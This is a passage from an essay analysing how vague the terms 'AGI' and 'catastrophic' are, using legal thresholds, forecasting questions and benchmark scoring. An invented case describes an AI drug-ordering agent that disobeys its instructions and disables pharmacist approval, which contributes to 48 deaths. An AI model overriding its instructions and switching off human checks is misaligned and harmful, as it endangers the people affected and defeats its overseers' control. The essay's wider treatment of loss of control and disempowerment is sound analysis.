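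Chen and his co-authors also conclude that current AI systems are generally intelligent, but paradigm cases can't establish that alone. Knowing that humans are at one end and calculators at the other doesn't tell us where a language model belongs. Commenters on Daily Nous criticised the extra steps in the argument. Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary starts by defining its subject as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", yet later dismisses tasks that need a body as an anthropocentric demand, though the definition was already about humans. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, because an enormous look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without being intelligent. Even if Chen and his co-authors are wrong about today's models, they could still be right that the word has clear cases.

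Helen Toner finds the term "AGI" less helpful than it used to be, though she doesn't call it meaningless. She describes the concept as a "fuzzy cloud". When AI systems were far from the cloud, people could point at it and all look in the same direction, but the best systems are now inside it. They meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so two people who use the word may have quite different systems in mind.

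She attributes the difficulty of dating AGI more to AI's uneven abilities than to its gradual progress. She thinks that if AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the rival definitions at about the same time. The word would have been just as vague, but that would have caused few problems.

Ethan Mollick, a prominent commentator on AI, called o3 a "jagged AGI" when it came out in April 2025. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", 19 months later, in November 2026. Someone who heard only the phrase "jagged AGI" could not tell which model he meant.

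### Is the date of any use?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a declaration of AGI would give nobody a reason to act. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. In their view, businesses will need decades to adopt AI because they have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise work, and laws have to change too. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do, and hold that no level of capability by itself makes control impossible.

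This conclusion doesn't follow from the gradualness of progress. Farmers usefully plan around the start of the rainy season, though no particular shower begins it. An exact date can also be useless. The best 50% horizon on METR's list passed 100 minutes in July 2025, and hardly anybody has a reason to care. The conclusion depends on Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast of slow adoption. Someone who expects fast adoption can accept everything they say about thresholds and still want to know roughly when AGI will come.

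They also go too far in saying that a declaration would have no implications for businesses. A contract can make an arbitrary date matter, and when they wrote, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft still attached consequences to a declaration of AGI.

AI that speeds up AI research is a harder case for them. They admit that they could be wrong about it and that it might produce sudden effects, so they want early-warning systems for it. But they deny that definitions of AGI would identify it, because a system could be AGI without being able to improve itself much, or the reverse. That seems right, and it suggests watching for the specific ability. Newsroom America mentions a November 2026 METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, and knowing whether the models there are AGI would add little to that finding.

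National security gives another reason not to wait for a date. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds. A state that waited until its rival had succeeded would be too late, so it has to choose earlier points at which to act. The paper lists defining the thresholds for escalation among the "wicked problems", whose requirements are ambiguous and change as people try to solve them.

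Toner recommends naming the milestone one expects to change things, such as fully automated AI research or AI that could get its energy and chips without people. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly want governments to revisit their plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks alone, or when it does more than half of AI research. These milestones also have borderline cases, but people who disagree about whether one has been reached are at least likely to be looking at the same evidence.

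### Dating by interval

Someone who still wants to date AGI's arrival can give a range. They can list the acceptable definitions, find when a system first met each one, and check which claims about the date are true under all of them.

In an invented example, AGI has five definitions, A to E. A system first meets A in 2024, B in 2026, C in 2027, D in 2029 and E in 2033. A historian looking back from 2045 knows all five dates.

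| Claim | Definitions on which it is true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrived before 2024 | None | False |
| AGI arrived in 2025 | None | False |
| AGI arrived in 2027 | C | Open |
| AGI arrived by the end of 2027 | A, B, C | Open |
| AGI arrived by the end of 2030 | A, B, C, D | Open |
| AGI arrived before 2040 | All | True |
| AGI arrived after 2033 | None | False |
| If AGI had arrived by the end of 2026, it had arrived by the end of 2029 | All | True |
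| AGI arrived in some year or other | All | True |

The results follow the supervaluationist's rule. An epistemicist can use the same table and read "open" as "unknowable".

The claim "AGI arrived by time *T*" is true if *T* is on or after the latest date given by the five definitions, false if *T* is before the earliest, and open in between. A claim that AGI arrived in a particular year is much harder to make true, because all five dates would have to fall in that year.

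"AGI arrived in 2025" is false, even though 2025 lies inside the range, but only because the historian accepts just five definitions. If the historian also accepted a sixth definition, slightly stricter than A, that a system first met in 2025, the claim would be open.

Each date can also be uncertain. The historian has to decide whether a system counts from the end of its training, its first use inside the company or its release. Tests lag behind all of these. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some, so the first system to meet a definition may be one that nobody tested.

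Measurement error makes the dates even less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. That factor is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the date on which AI first reached a given horizon could be off by nearly five months either way. Better data would reduce this error, but it wouldn't close the gap between 2024 and 2033, which comes from the definitions.

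Real gaps can be much wider than nine years. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Definitions don't explain every disagreement. People in the same organisation who share a definition and data still give very different dates, and rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

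### Why "before 2040" can be settled and "in 2027" cannot

The historian can settle the claim that AGI arrived before 2040 without choosing a definition, because all five dates are earlier than that. She could have settled it as soon as a system met E in 2033. In 2030 it was still unsettled, because a system had met the other four definitions but she could only forecast when one would meet E, and an obstacle might have delayed that past 2040.

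She already knows exactly what every system could do in every year, and the claim with "in 2027" is still true on definition C and false on the other four. Waiting would help only if people dropped definitions until the remaining ones agreed. The claim would be true if they kept only C and false if they dropped C.

A forecaster working in 2026 faces both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose systems have already met A and B, and she thinks there is a 95% chance that a system will meet C by the end of 2030, an 80% chance for D and a 30% chance for E. The claim "AGI arrived by the end of 2030" can be true on all five definitions only if a system meets E, so the chance of that is at most 30%. The claim can't be false on all five, because systems have already met A and B. So the chance that it will still be open at the end of 2030 is at least 70%. If she reported a single probability for "AGI by 2030",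 her readers couldn't tell whether she was unsure how the technology would progress or what "AGI" means.

A claim that AGI arrived before a given date may stay open however late the date is. John Searle held that thinking requires consciousness. A definition of AGI that included this condition might never be met, or nobody might be able to tell if it were. ARC Prize's definition, read strictly, might never be met either. If the historian has to allow a definition like these, the claim that AGI arrived before 2040 stays open, and so does the claim that it arrived before 3000.

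## Deciding whether an outcome was catastrophic

Knowing how many people died doesn't always settle whether an outcome was catastrophic. The officials who argued about the heatwave knew that about 900 people had died and still couldn't say whether that was enough. Legislators and researchers have tried to avoid such arguments by setting a numerical threshold, but their thresholds differ enormously.

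### From 50 deaths to 800 million

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers developers of the largest AI models, which it calls frontier models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

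- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), now has the same wording and numbers as California's. The original bill, also published by the Senate, defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that aligned the two laws, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

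Researchers use much higher thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), count an event as catastrophic if it causes roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of the book. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

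| Definition | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Roughly 10 million | Roughly $10 trillion |
| Forecasting tournament | More than about 800 million | Not counted |

The tournament's threshold is about 16 million times the legal one. Bostrom and Ćirković's is 200,000 times the legal one for deaths but 10,000 times for money.

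These definitions are better read as defining different concepts than as precisifications of one. If they were precisifications of one concept, any disaster that met some of them but not others would be a borderline catastrophe, including the Second World War, which killed tens of millions of people but well under 10% of humanity. A factory explosion that killed 60 people would also be a borderline *global* catastrophe, although it clearly isn't a global catastrophe. The definitions also have different purposes. California wants early warning of dangerous AI, while Bostrom and Ćirković wanted to study threats to the whole world, so they could accept each other's numbers without changing their own views.

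Thresholds of 50 and 100 deaths, by contrast, do look like two precisifications of one concept. An early analysis of SB 53 by the California State Assembly gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later analysis gives it as more than 50. Either number would have served the same purpose.

Forecasts of "doom" often conflate different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who give a probability of doom mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The choice of definition can change the estimate a lot. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert in the tournament put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. For superforecasters, who have good records on short-range questions, the medians were 9% and 1%.

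The experts were more worried than the superforecasters. Both groups answered the same questions, so they disagreed about the world rather than about definitions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly moved either side.

### What the numbers leave open

Even with a threshold for deaths, people can disagree about whether to count a patient who would have died within the week anyway. They can also disagree about whether a survivor's injury is "serious". SB 53 counts damage to intangible property, but people could still disagree about how much a stolen trade secret was worth.

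The period over which deaths are counted matters as much as the total. Suppose some effect of AI killed 1% of the population every year for 20 years. Ignoring births, nearly a fifth of humanity would die, but never more than 5% in any five years, so the deaths would not meet the tournament's definition. Without a time limit, though, almost any persistent cause of death would eventually pass the threshold.

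It can also be unclear what counts as one event. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) observes that people naturally treat the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami as part of the tsunami. She finds COVID-19 harder because it also affected education, the economy and culture for years, and arguably these effects should count towards how large a catastrophe the pandemic was.

Some people call an event catastrophic only if its victims can't recover, but recovery comes in degrees and may take generations. Under one exact definition that forecasters have used, civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery if the population stays below one million for at least a million years, a condition that no forecaster will live long enough to check.

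The hardest question is often how much AI contributed. "Cause" is too broad by itself. In an example from Greaves, helping someone across a road could change which people are later born, and one of them might set up a world dictatorship a century later. To avoid calling the help a catastrophe, she considers requiring that the chain of causes be predictable, or that small changes at the start would not break it. Either requirement would also stop people from blaming a route-planning app for every crime committed by someone whose parents met because of it. But predictability comes in degrees, so "caused by AI" would still have borderline cases, as does "materially contribute", which SB 53 doesn't define.

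### Forty-eight deaths in twelve hospitals

In this invented case, a chain of 12 hospitals uses an agent built on a frontier model to order its drugs. In January, the agent disobeys its instructions by switching off pharmacist approval for substitutions, and replaces a painkiller with a more concentrated version. By the end of June, 48 patients have died of overdoses, four in each hospital. Another four survive after two days to three weeks in intensive care.

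The agent was one of three causes. The labels on the two versions of the drug look almost the same, and short-staffed wards skipped a second check that would have caught most of the errors. Investigators agree that nearly all the patients would have lived if any one of the three had been different.

SB 53 defines a risk, not an outcome, but its wording can serve as a test of whether the harm reached a catastrophic scale. The 48 deaths fall just short of "more than 50". Three vague terms still affect the answer:

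- On a strict reading of "serious injury", none of the four survivors counts. On a middling reading, the two with the longest stays do, and on a lax one, all four do. The total is therefore 48, 50 or 52.
- The "single incident" could be the agent's change in January, or each hospital could have had its own incident.
- The agent "materially contributed" if it is enough that the deaths would not have happened without it, but perhaps not if it had to be the main cause.

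If all of these readings are acceptable, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The harm reaches the threshold in only one of them, where all four survivors are counted, there is one incident, and the easier test of contribution applies. It would not have reached the early draft's threshold of 100 in any of them.

For a supervaluationist, it is neither true nor false that the harm reached the legal threshold, although 11 of the 12 combinations make the claim false. More deaths might not settle it. If 5,000 patients had died, spread evenly across the hospitals, every hospital would have passed 50 on its own, but people could still dispute whether the agent had materially contributed. The supervaluationist can settle some related claims, such as the claim that no single hospital had more than 50 casualties, which is true on every combination.

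An epistemicist thinks each of the three terms has an exact boundary, so the harm either reached the threshold or did not. If the 12 combinations are equally likely to be correct, the chance that it did is 1 in 12.

Degree theorists disagree about how true a claim is when it combines several vague conditions. With equal weights, "more than 50 people died or were seriously injured" is true to degree 1/3, and each of the other two conditions is true to degree 1/2. Under Łukasiewicz's rule for "and", the whole claim is only as true as its least true part, so its degree is 0.33. Its verity in Edgington's sense is only 0.08 if the readings vary independently. Verity falls with each vague condition that legislators add, which seems right for a claim that has to meet all of them.

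According to contextualism, the hospitals' staff can be correct when they call the deaths a catastrophe, and researchers who study threats to civilisation can also be correct when they deny it. SB 53 fixes the number of casualties for legal purposes but leaves the standard for "serious" to the context. According to its opening, the state needs prompt news of emerging dangers. That purpose favours a low standard, under which all four survivors' injuries count as serious.

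### What a court, an insurer and a forecaster would do

A court might be able to avoid deciding whether the outcome was catastrophic. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. AGORA's text of the law sets no minimum number of victims for this kind of incident. If the state sued the developer for failing to report, the court would have to decide whether the developer had lost control of the model, but not whether there were more than 50 victims.

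If the case did depend on "catastrophic risk", the court would look at what the developer could have foreseen. A fault that killed 48 people might easily have killed 500, so a toll below the threshold doesn't show that the risk was below it. The law also makes harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" reportable, and it is unclear whether a risk of killing more than 50 people has materialised when 48 die. A court that had to decide this would choose a reading and justify it, probably by the statute's purpose.

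An insurer would start from the policy. Suppose the hospitals pay the first $5 million for each event, their policy covers up to the next $100 million, and each death leads to a $4 million claim. The claims total $192 million.

| What counts as one event | Number of events | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's change in January | 1 | $100 million |
| The deaths in one hospital | 12 | $132 million |
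| Each death | 48 | Nothing |

If the deaths count as one event, the claims exceed the limit. If they count as 12, each hospital claims $16 million and recovers $11 million. If they count as 48, no claim exceeds the first $5 million, so the hospitals recover nothing. None of these sums depends on whether the deaths were a catastrophe. A careful insurer would therefore define "event" before selling the policy, perhaps as all losses caused by the same software change.

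A forecaster may be asked whether an AI incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a given year. Once she knows the toll, she is unsure only how the question's organisers will read "incident" and "seriously". She should look at how they have decided similar questions and, if they allow partial resolution, estimate the value they will choose. The epistemicist's 8% is of little use to her, because the organisers might be much more likely to adopt one reading than another.

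### A graded scale

Instead of a threshold, someone could say how catastrophic an outcome was, from 0 to 1. A simple scale for deaths needs two endpoints: *L*, the highest toll that is clearly not catastrophic, and *U*, the lowest that clearly is. For a toll of *d* between them,

degree = (log *d* − log *L*) / (log *U* − log *L*).

Death tolls below *L* score 0 and those above *U* score 1. The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in deaths between *L* and *U* adds the same amount to the score. On a linear scale that ended at 10 million, 900 deaths would score less than 0.0001, and almost every disaster in history would score close to zero.

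The scale's endpoints largely determine the result. A city's emergency planners might choose 1 and 10,000. Someone concerned with countries might choose 10 and 10 million, and a third person might choose the legal threshold and the tournament's.

| Deaths | From 1 to 10,000 | From 10 to 10 million | From 50 to 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 900 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
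| 1 million | 1 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 10 million | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |

The heatwave, which killed 900 people, is therefore mostly catastrophic on the planners' scale and barely catastrophic on the last one. For small disasters, the lower endpoint affects the score more than the upper one. Starting the middle scale at 100 deaths instead of 10 would lower the heatwave's score from 0.33 to 0.19, whereas raising the top from 10 million to 100 million would lower it only to 0.28. For a disaster that killed a million people, the upper endpoint has the larger effect.

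On all three scales, a larger toll is never less catastrophic than a smaller one, but little else about them is safe to rely on. They can only represent how well the word "catastrophic" fits a disaster, not how bad the disaster is. Going from 50 deaths to 51 adds as much to the score as going from 5 million to 5.1 million, though the second increase is 100,000 times as large. The scale also leaves out money, so an attack that destroyed $2 billion of property and killed nobody would score 0. Adding a money scale would require weights, which would raise the same problems as the weights in the AGI score.

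### Harm that builds up slowly

The hospital deaths at least began with one change to one system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with no such starting point. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work. As AI replaces that work, companies and governments have less reason to do what people want, and people lose the means to make them do it. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities and without AI plotting against anyone.

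The process can be set out as a sorites argument. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. Suppose that this share falls to zero a tenth of a percentage point at a time. None of the 600 steps alone seems to make people lose control of their future. Anyone who accepts this about every step must conclude that people are no more disempowered at the end than they are now.

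Labour's share is too simple a measure, because people might earn nothing from work and still live well on investments or state payments. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking several things, including how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex legislation has become, though these measures could give conflicting results. They call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when people struggle to meet basic needs. They regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, but someone who thinks a catastrophe has to involve suffering could accept their whole forecast and still deny that relative disempowerment would be catastrophic.

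Some definitions rule out slow catastrophes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad in total. The California and New York laws also require a single incident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent behind it and no single defining event. Gradual loss of control could therefore do great harm without ever meeting the legal definition.

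Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that small disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. In her example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses have left the world fragile, and a cyberattack on power grids on three continents causes it to collapse. A historian could date the collapse to the attack, but it would be misleading to call the attack the whole catastrophe, because a stronger society might have survived it.

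A trigger of this kind also changes the sorites argument. Kasirzadeh compares a system at its tipping point to glass that shatters under increasing pressure. If society has such a tipping point, one small step does make an enormous difference, and researchers might discover which step it is. The boundary of "disempowered" may not be discoverable in this way. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" as an open research question. Even if researchers find tipping points, they will still have to decide what "critically" means.

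The steps may also be larger than the argument assumes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If a new model let companies replace a large part of their staff within a year, few people would have trouble saying when things had changed.

Waiting for a clear case of disempowerment is riskier than waiting for a clear case of most other vague terms, because people need influence to reverse a loss of influence. A government that wants to prevent disempowerment has to act while it is still debatable whether the word applies, and any exact trigger it chooses, such as labour's share of national income falling to 40%, will be somewhat arbitrary.

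### Borderline existential catastrophes

Kasirzadeh writes about existential catastrophes, as do Kulveit and colleagues. These include extinction and outcomes about as bad. One definition that Greaves considers close to the best is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. This expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. She admits that "a large fraction" is vague but thinks it should be, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. She suggests 90% as a cutoff but says that 50% would also be reasonable.

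Greaves's example of a world dictatorship shows why the choice matters. The regime has about a 1% chance of being overthrown, and otherwise it will last until humanity dies out. On a definition that requires the best possible future to be out of reach, this would not be an existential catastrophe, because that future is still possible. Greaves thinks it plainly is one. If we assume for simplicity that life under the regime is worth no more than extinction and that overthrowing it would restore everything, the takeover destroys about 99% of the future's expected value, which is above both cutoffs.

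If the chance of overthrow were 30%, the loss would be 70%, so the takeover would be an existential catastrophe under the 50% cutoff but not under the 90% one. Any chance of overthrow between 10% and 50% gives a similar borderline case.

Greaves also describes a dictatorship that only its inner circle knows is permanent. Everyone else may be unsure whether a catastrophe has happened, but that is because they are missing a fact, not because the case is borderline. She prefers to say that the catastrophe happened when the regime took power, and that anyone who later learns the regime is permanent is discovering a catastrophe that had already happened.

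## Writing resolution criteria, and where vagueness returns

Greaves can leave "a large fraction" vague because nobody has to settle a bet with her definition. People who bet on AGI or score forecasts about it need written rules that produce an answer, which forecasters call resolution criteria. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" and did not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that a year later. Benaich marked two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He holds that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" specifies none.

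### Measure, cutoff, date, source and judge

To make a question about AGI decidable, its writer has to choose a measure, a cutoff, a date, a source and someone to settle the question if the source fails. The table uses an invented test to show how this might work for "Will there be AGI by 2027?"

| Part | Vague version | Decidable version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | As capable as people | Number of 200 listed office tasks on which graders, not knowing who did the work, rate the system at least as good as an experienced worker |
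| Cutoff | Most tasks | At least 160 of the 200 |
| Date | By 2027 | Results published by the end of 31 December 2027, UTC |
| Source | Experts agree | The results page of a named testing organisation |
| Fallback judge | None | A named panel of three, by majority vote, if the organisation publishes no result |

People often specify the date too loosely. "By 2027" can mean before 2027 starts or before it ends. The writer also has to specify which event must meet the deadline, because a model might finish training in November, go on sale in December and get its test result in January.

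A vague resolution source can put people off betting. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on whether "industry experts" agreed that it had happened. One trader wanted to bet but rejected that rule because they considered industry experts biased. *Long list of AI questions* handles questions that need a subjective ruling more carefully, and words many of them so that a "resolution council" would make the ruling.

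### A low, middle or high cutoff

In the row of 101 systems, any cutoff from 41 to 71 classifies all the clear cases correctly. A cutoff of 35 would count as AGI some systems that clearly aren't, and a cutoff of 80 would leave out some that clearly are. Between 41 and 71, the choice depends mostly on which mistake would be worse.

A cutoff of 41 works well as an early warning. If no system has reached it, AGI clearly hasn't arrived. But a "yes" could mean only that somebody has built system 41, which falls short of 30 of the 31 acceptable cutoffs.

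With a cutoff of 71, by contrast, a "yes" means that AGI has clearly arrived, but a "no" leaves the matter open. This cutoff suits a prize, or a contract under which somebody loses valuable rights once AGI exists. The LEAP panel, a group of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a high cutoff. According to Lee, the panel counts a system as AGI only if it beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050, 23 years after Benaich's. Some of that gap may come from how AGI is defined, but nobody can tell how much, because Benaich didn't define it.

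A cutoff of 56 is at most 15 places from any other acceptable cutoff, whereas 41 and 71 are 30 places apart. That makes 56 a reasonable compromise for two people who want to bet but prefer different definitions. They learn less about the clear cases, though, because neither a "yes" nor a "no" shows whether the best system is borderline. Someone who wants to know that can ask two questions, with cutoffs of 41 and 71. If the answers are "yes" and "no" respectively, the best system is somewhere from 41 to 70.

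No argument will show that 56 is a better cutoff than 55 or 57, but somebody still has to choose a number, just as a railway has to print 12:04 or 12:05 in its timetable rather than "noonish". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging a precisification by how simple and fruitful it is and how well it preserves existing usage. By that standard, 80% is a better cutoff than 81.3%, because people can remember it and are less likely to suspect that somebody picked it to suit a particular model. They will still suspect this if the writer chooses the number after seeing the scores.

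### Metaculus's questions on AGI

Two of the best-known attempts to make AGI decidable are on Metaculus, a forecasting site. In January 2020 a user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. A single system has to:

- pass, reliably, the kind of Turing test used for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges can't tell from a person
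- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

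A second question, on "general" AI, opened that August. Its conditions are ones that at least some people could meet. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces an early version, in which a system has to:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic equipment
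- average at least 90% on a question-and-answer dataset that Dan Hendrycks and others compiled from many subjects, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with a single answer to each

Both questions require the system to be "unified". In the second question, this means integrated enough to explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress as it builds the car. The rule is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together" from specialised parts, but it leaves a good deal unclear. A language model that directs a separate program for moving a robot's hands could report its progress, yet it looks cobbled together. A single model trained on each of the four tests in turn would have no separate parts, but it might be no good at anything else.

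The second question can resolve in three ways, whichever comes first. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, a system's developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith can decide by majority vote. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the judgement comes later.

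The developers' route lets a company settle a question in which it has a stake, and the only safeguard is the requirement that its claim be "credible". Greg Brockman's remark that he personally thinks OpenAI has reached AGI wouldn't be enough, because he wasn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra could pass these four tests.

People disagree about whether the harder criteria are too hard or too easy. Andy Matuschak, a software designer, called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" and thought the harder criteria described a weak superintelligence. The seven traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%. The market's creator will resolve it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so the resolution depends on the word that the criteria were supposed to replace.

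### How the forecasts have moved

The table gives the median forecast for each question at several dates. The earliest figures come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
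| August 2025 | | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Both questions were still open at the last of these dates, and neither is due to close until about 2200. Forecasters also disagreed widely about when general AI would arrive. The middle half of their forecasts ran from March 2028 to October 2036, according to Metaculus.

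Between December 2024 and October 2025, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved ten months later, so the milestone stayed about two years away. Models were improving quickly at the time. The median may have moved because forecasters had begun to doubt that anyone would run the remaining tests. The median for general AI moved more than three years later during 2025, and most of the way back in 2026. Readers can't tell from the medians alone how much of this movement reflects views about technology and how much reflects views about the criteria.

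The problem can also affect other forecasts that depend on the date of weak AGI. Metaculus also has a question on how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median forecast is 28.1. If a missing test delays the official date of weak AGI by a year, the interval shrinks by a year without any change in the technology.

### Criteria that aged badly

The Loebner Prize is the clearest example of a criterion that aged badly. Its organisers last held the contest in 2019 and never awarded the silver prize. The question can still be resolved because its wording accepts another test of the same kind, but now somebody has to decide which tests are similar. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the Loebner condition the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

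By February 2026 Ethan Mollick thought AI had already met the question's criteria. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports his tally, in which GPT-4.5 passed an equivalent Turing test, GPT-3 met the Winograd condition and GPT-4 met the SAT condition, leaving only the Atari game. Those are three different models, though, and the question requires a single system. A later model could probably do everything these three did, but the tally doesn't show that one has.

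The SAT condition has a different weakness. Modern models train on so much of the internet that an outsider can hardly confirm that a model's training data included fewer than ten SAT exams, and its developer might not be able to either.

*Montezuma's Revenge* was a popular challenge for game-playing AI in the 2010s, but AI companies now have little reason to play it. Matuschak was fairly confident that a specially trained GPT-4 could meet the other three conditions, and doubted only that it could run fast enough for the game. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that current models are fast enough, because those games wait for the player to move, unlike *Montezuma's Revenge*. The simplest test would be to connect a current model to the game.

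The question on general AI changed while forecasters were using it. A copy from February 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, requires an average of 90% on Hendrycks's dataset but no longer requires 75% in every subject. The change seems sensible, since a faulty answer key in one subject could have made the old condition impossible to meet. But forecasts made under the old wording now apply to something slightly easier. The question's link to the Ferrari assembly guide also now leads to an archived copy.

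Both questions require success on every test, so the date depends on the least convenient one. Marcus and Brundage's rule of eight tasks out of ten holds up better as tests age, because two of the tasks can become impractical without blocking a "yes". Question writers can also specify in advance what will replace a test that nobody runs any more.

### Which Astra scored 62.7%?

A criterion that sets a percentage on a named benchmark can still be ambiguous, because scores can depend on the harness (the software that connects a model to the test). On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one that kept its reasoning. If two people had bet in July 2026 on whether any AI system would score 80% by the end of the year, each could now cite a result from ARC Prize to claim the money.

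ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The table shows how many of the six runs would pass at various cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Standard harness | Harness that kept reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 50% | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 80% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 99% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Changing the cutoff from 50% to 80% changes the outcome with only one of the two harnesses. Astra is not the only model whose score depends on the harness. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations.

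ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. The standard one compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Naming ARC Prize as the source would not settle the bet, because its leaderboard will list both results, but naming the developer would settle it, at least in this case, because OpenAI gives 99.9% on its launch page.

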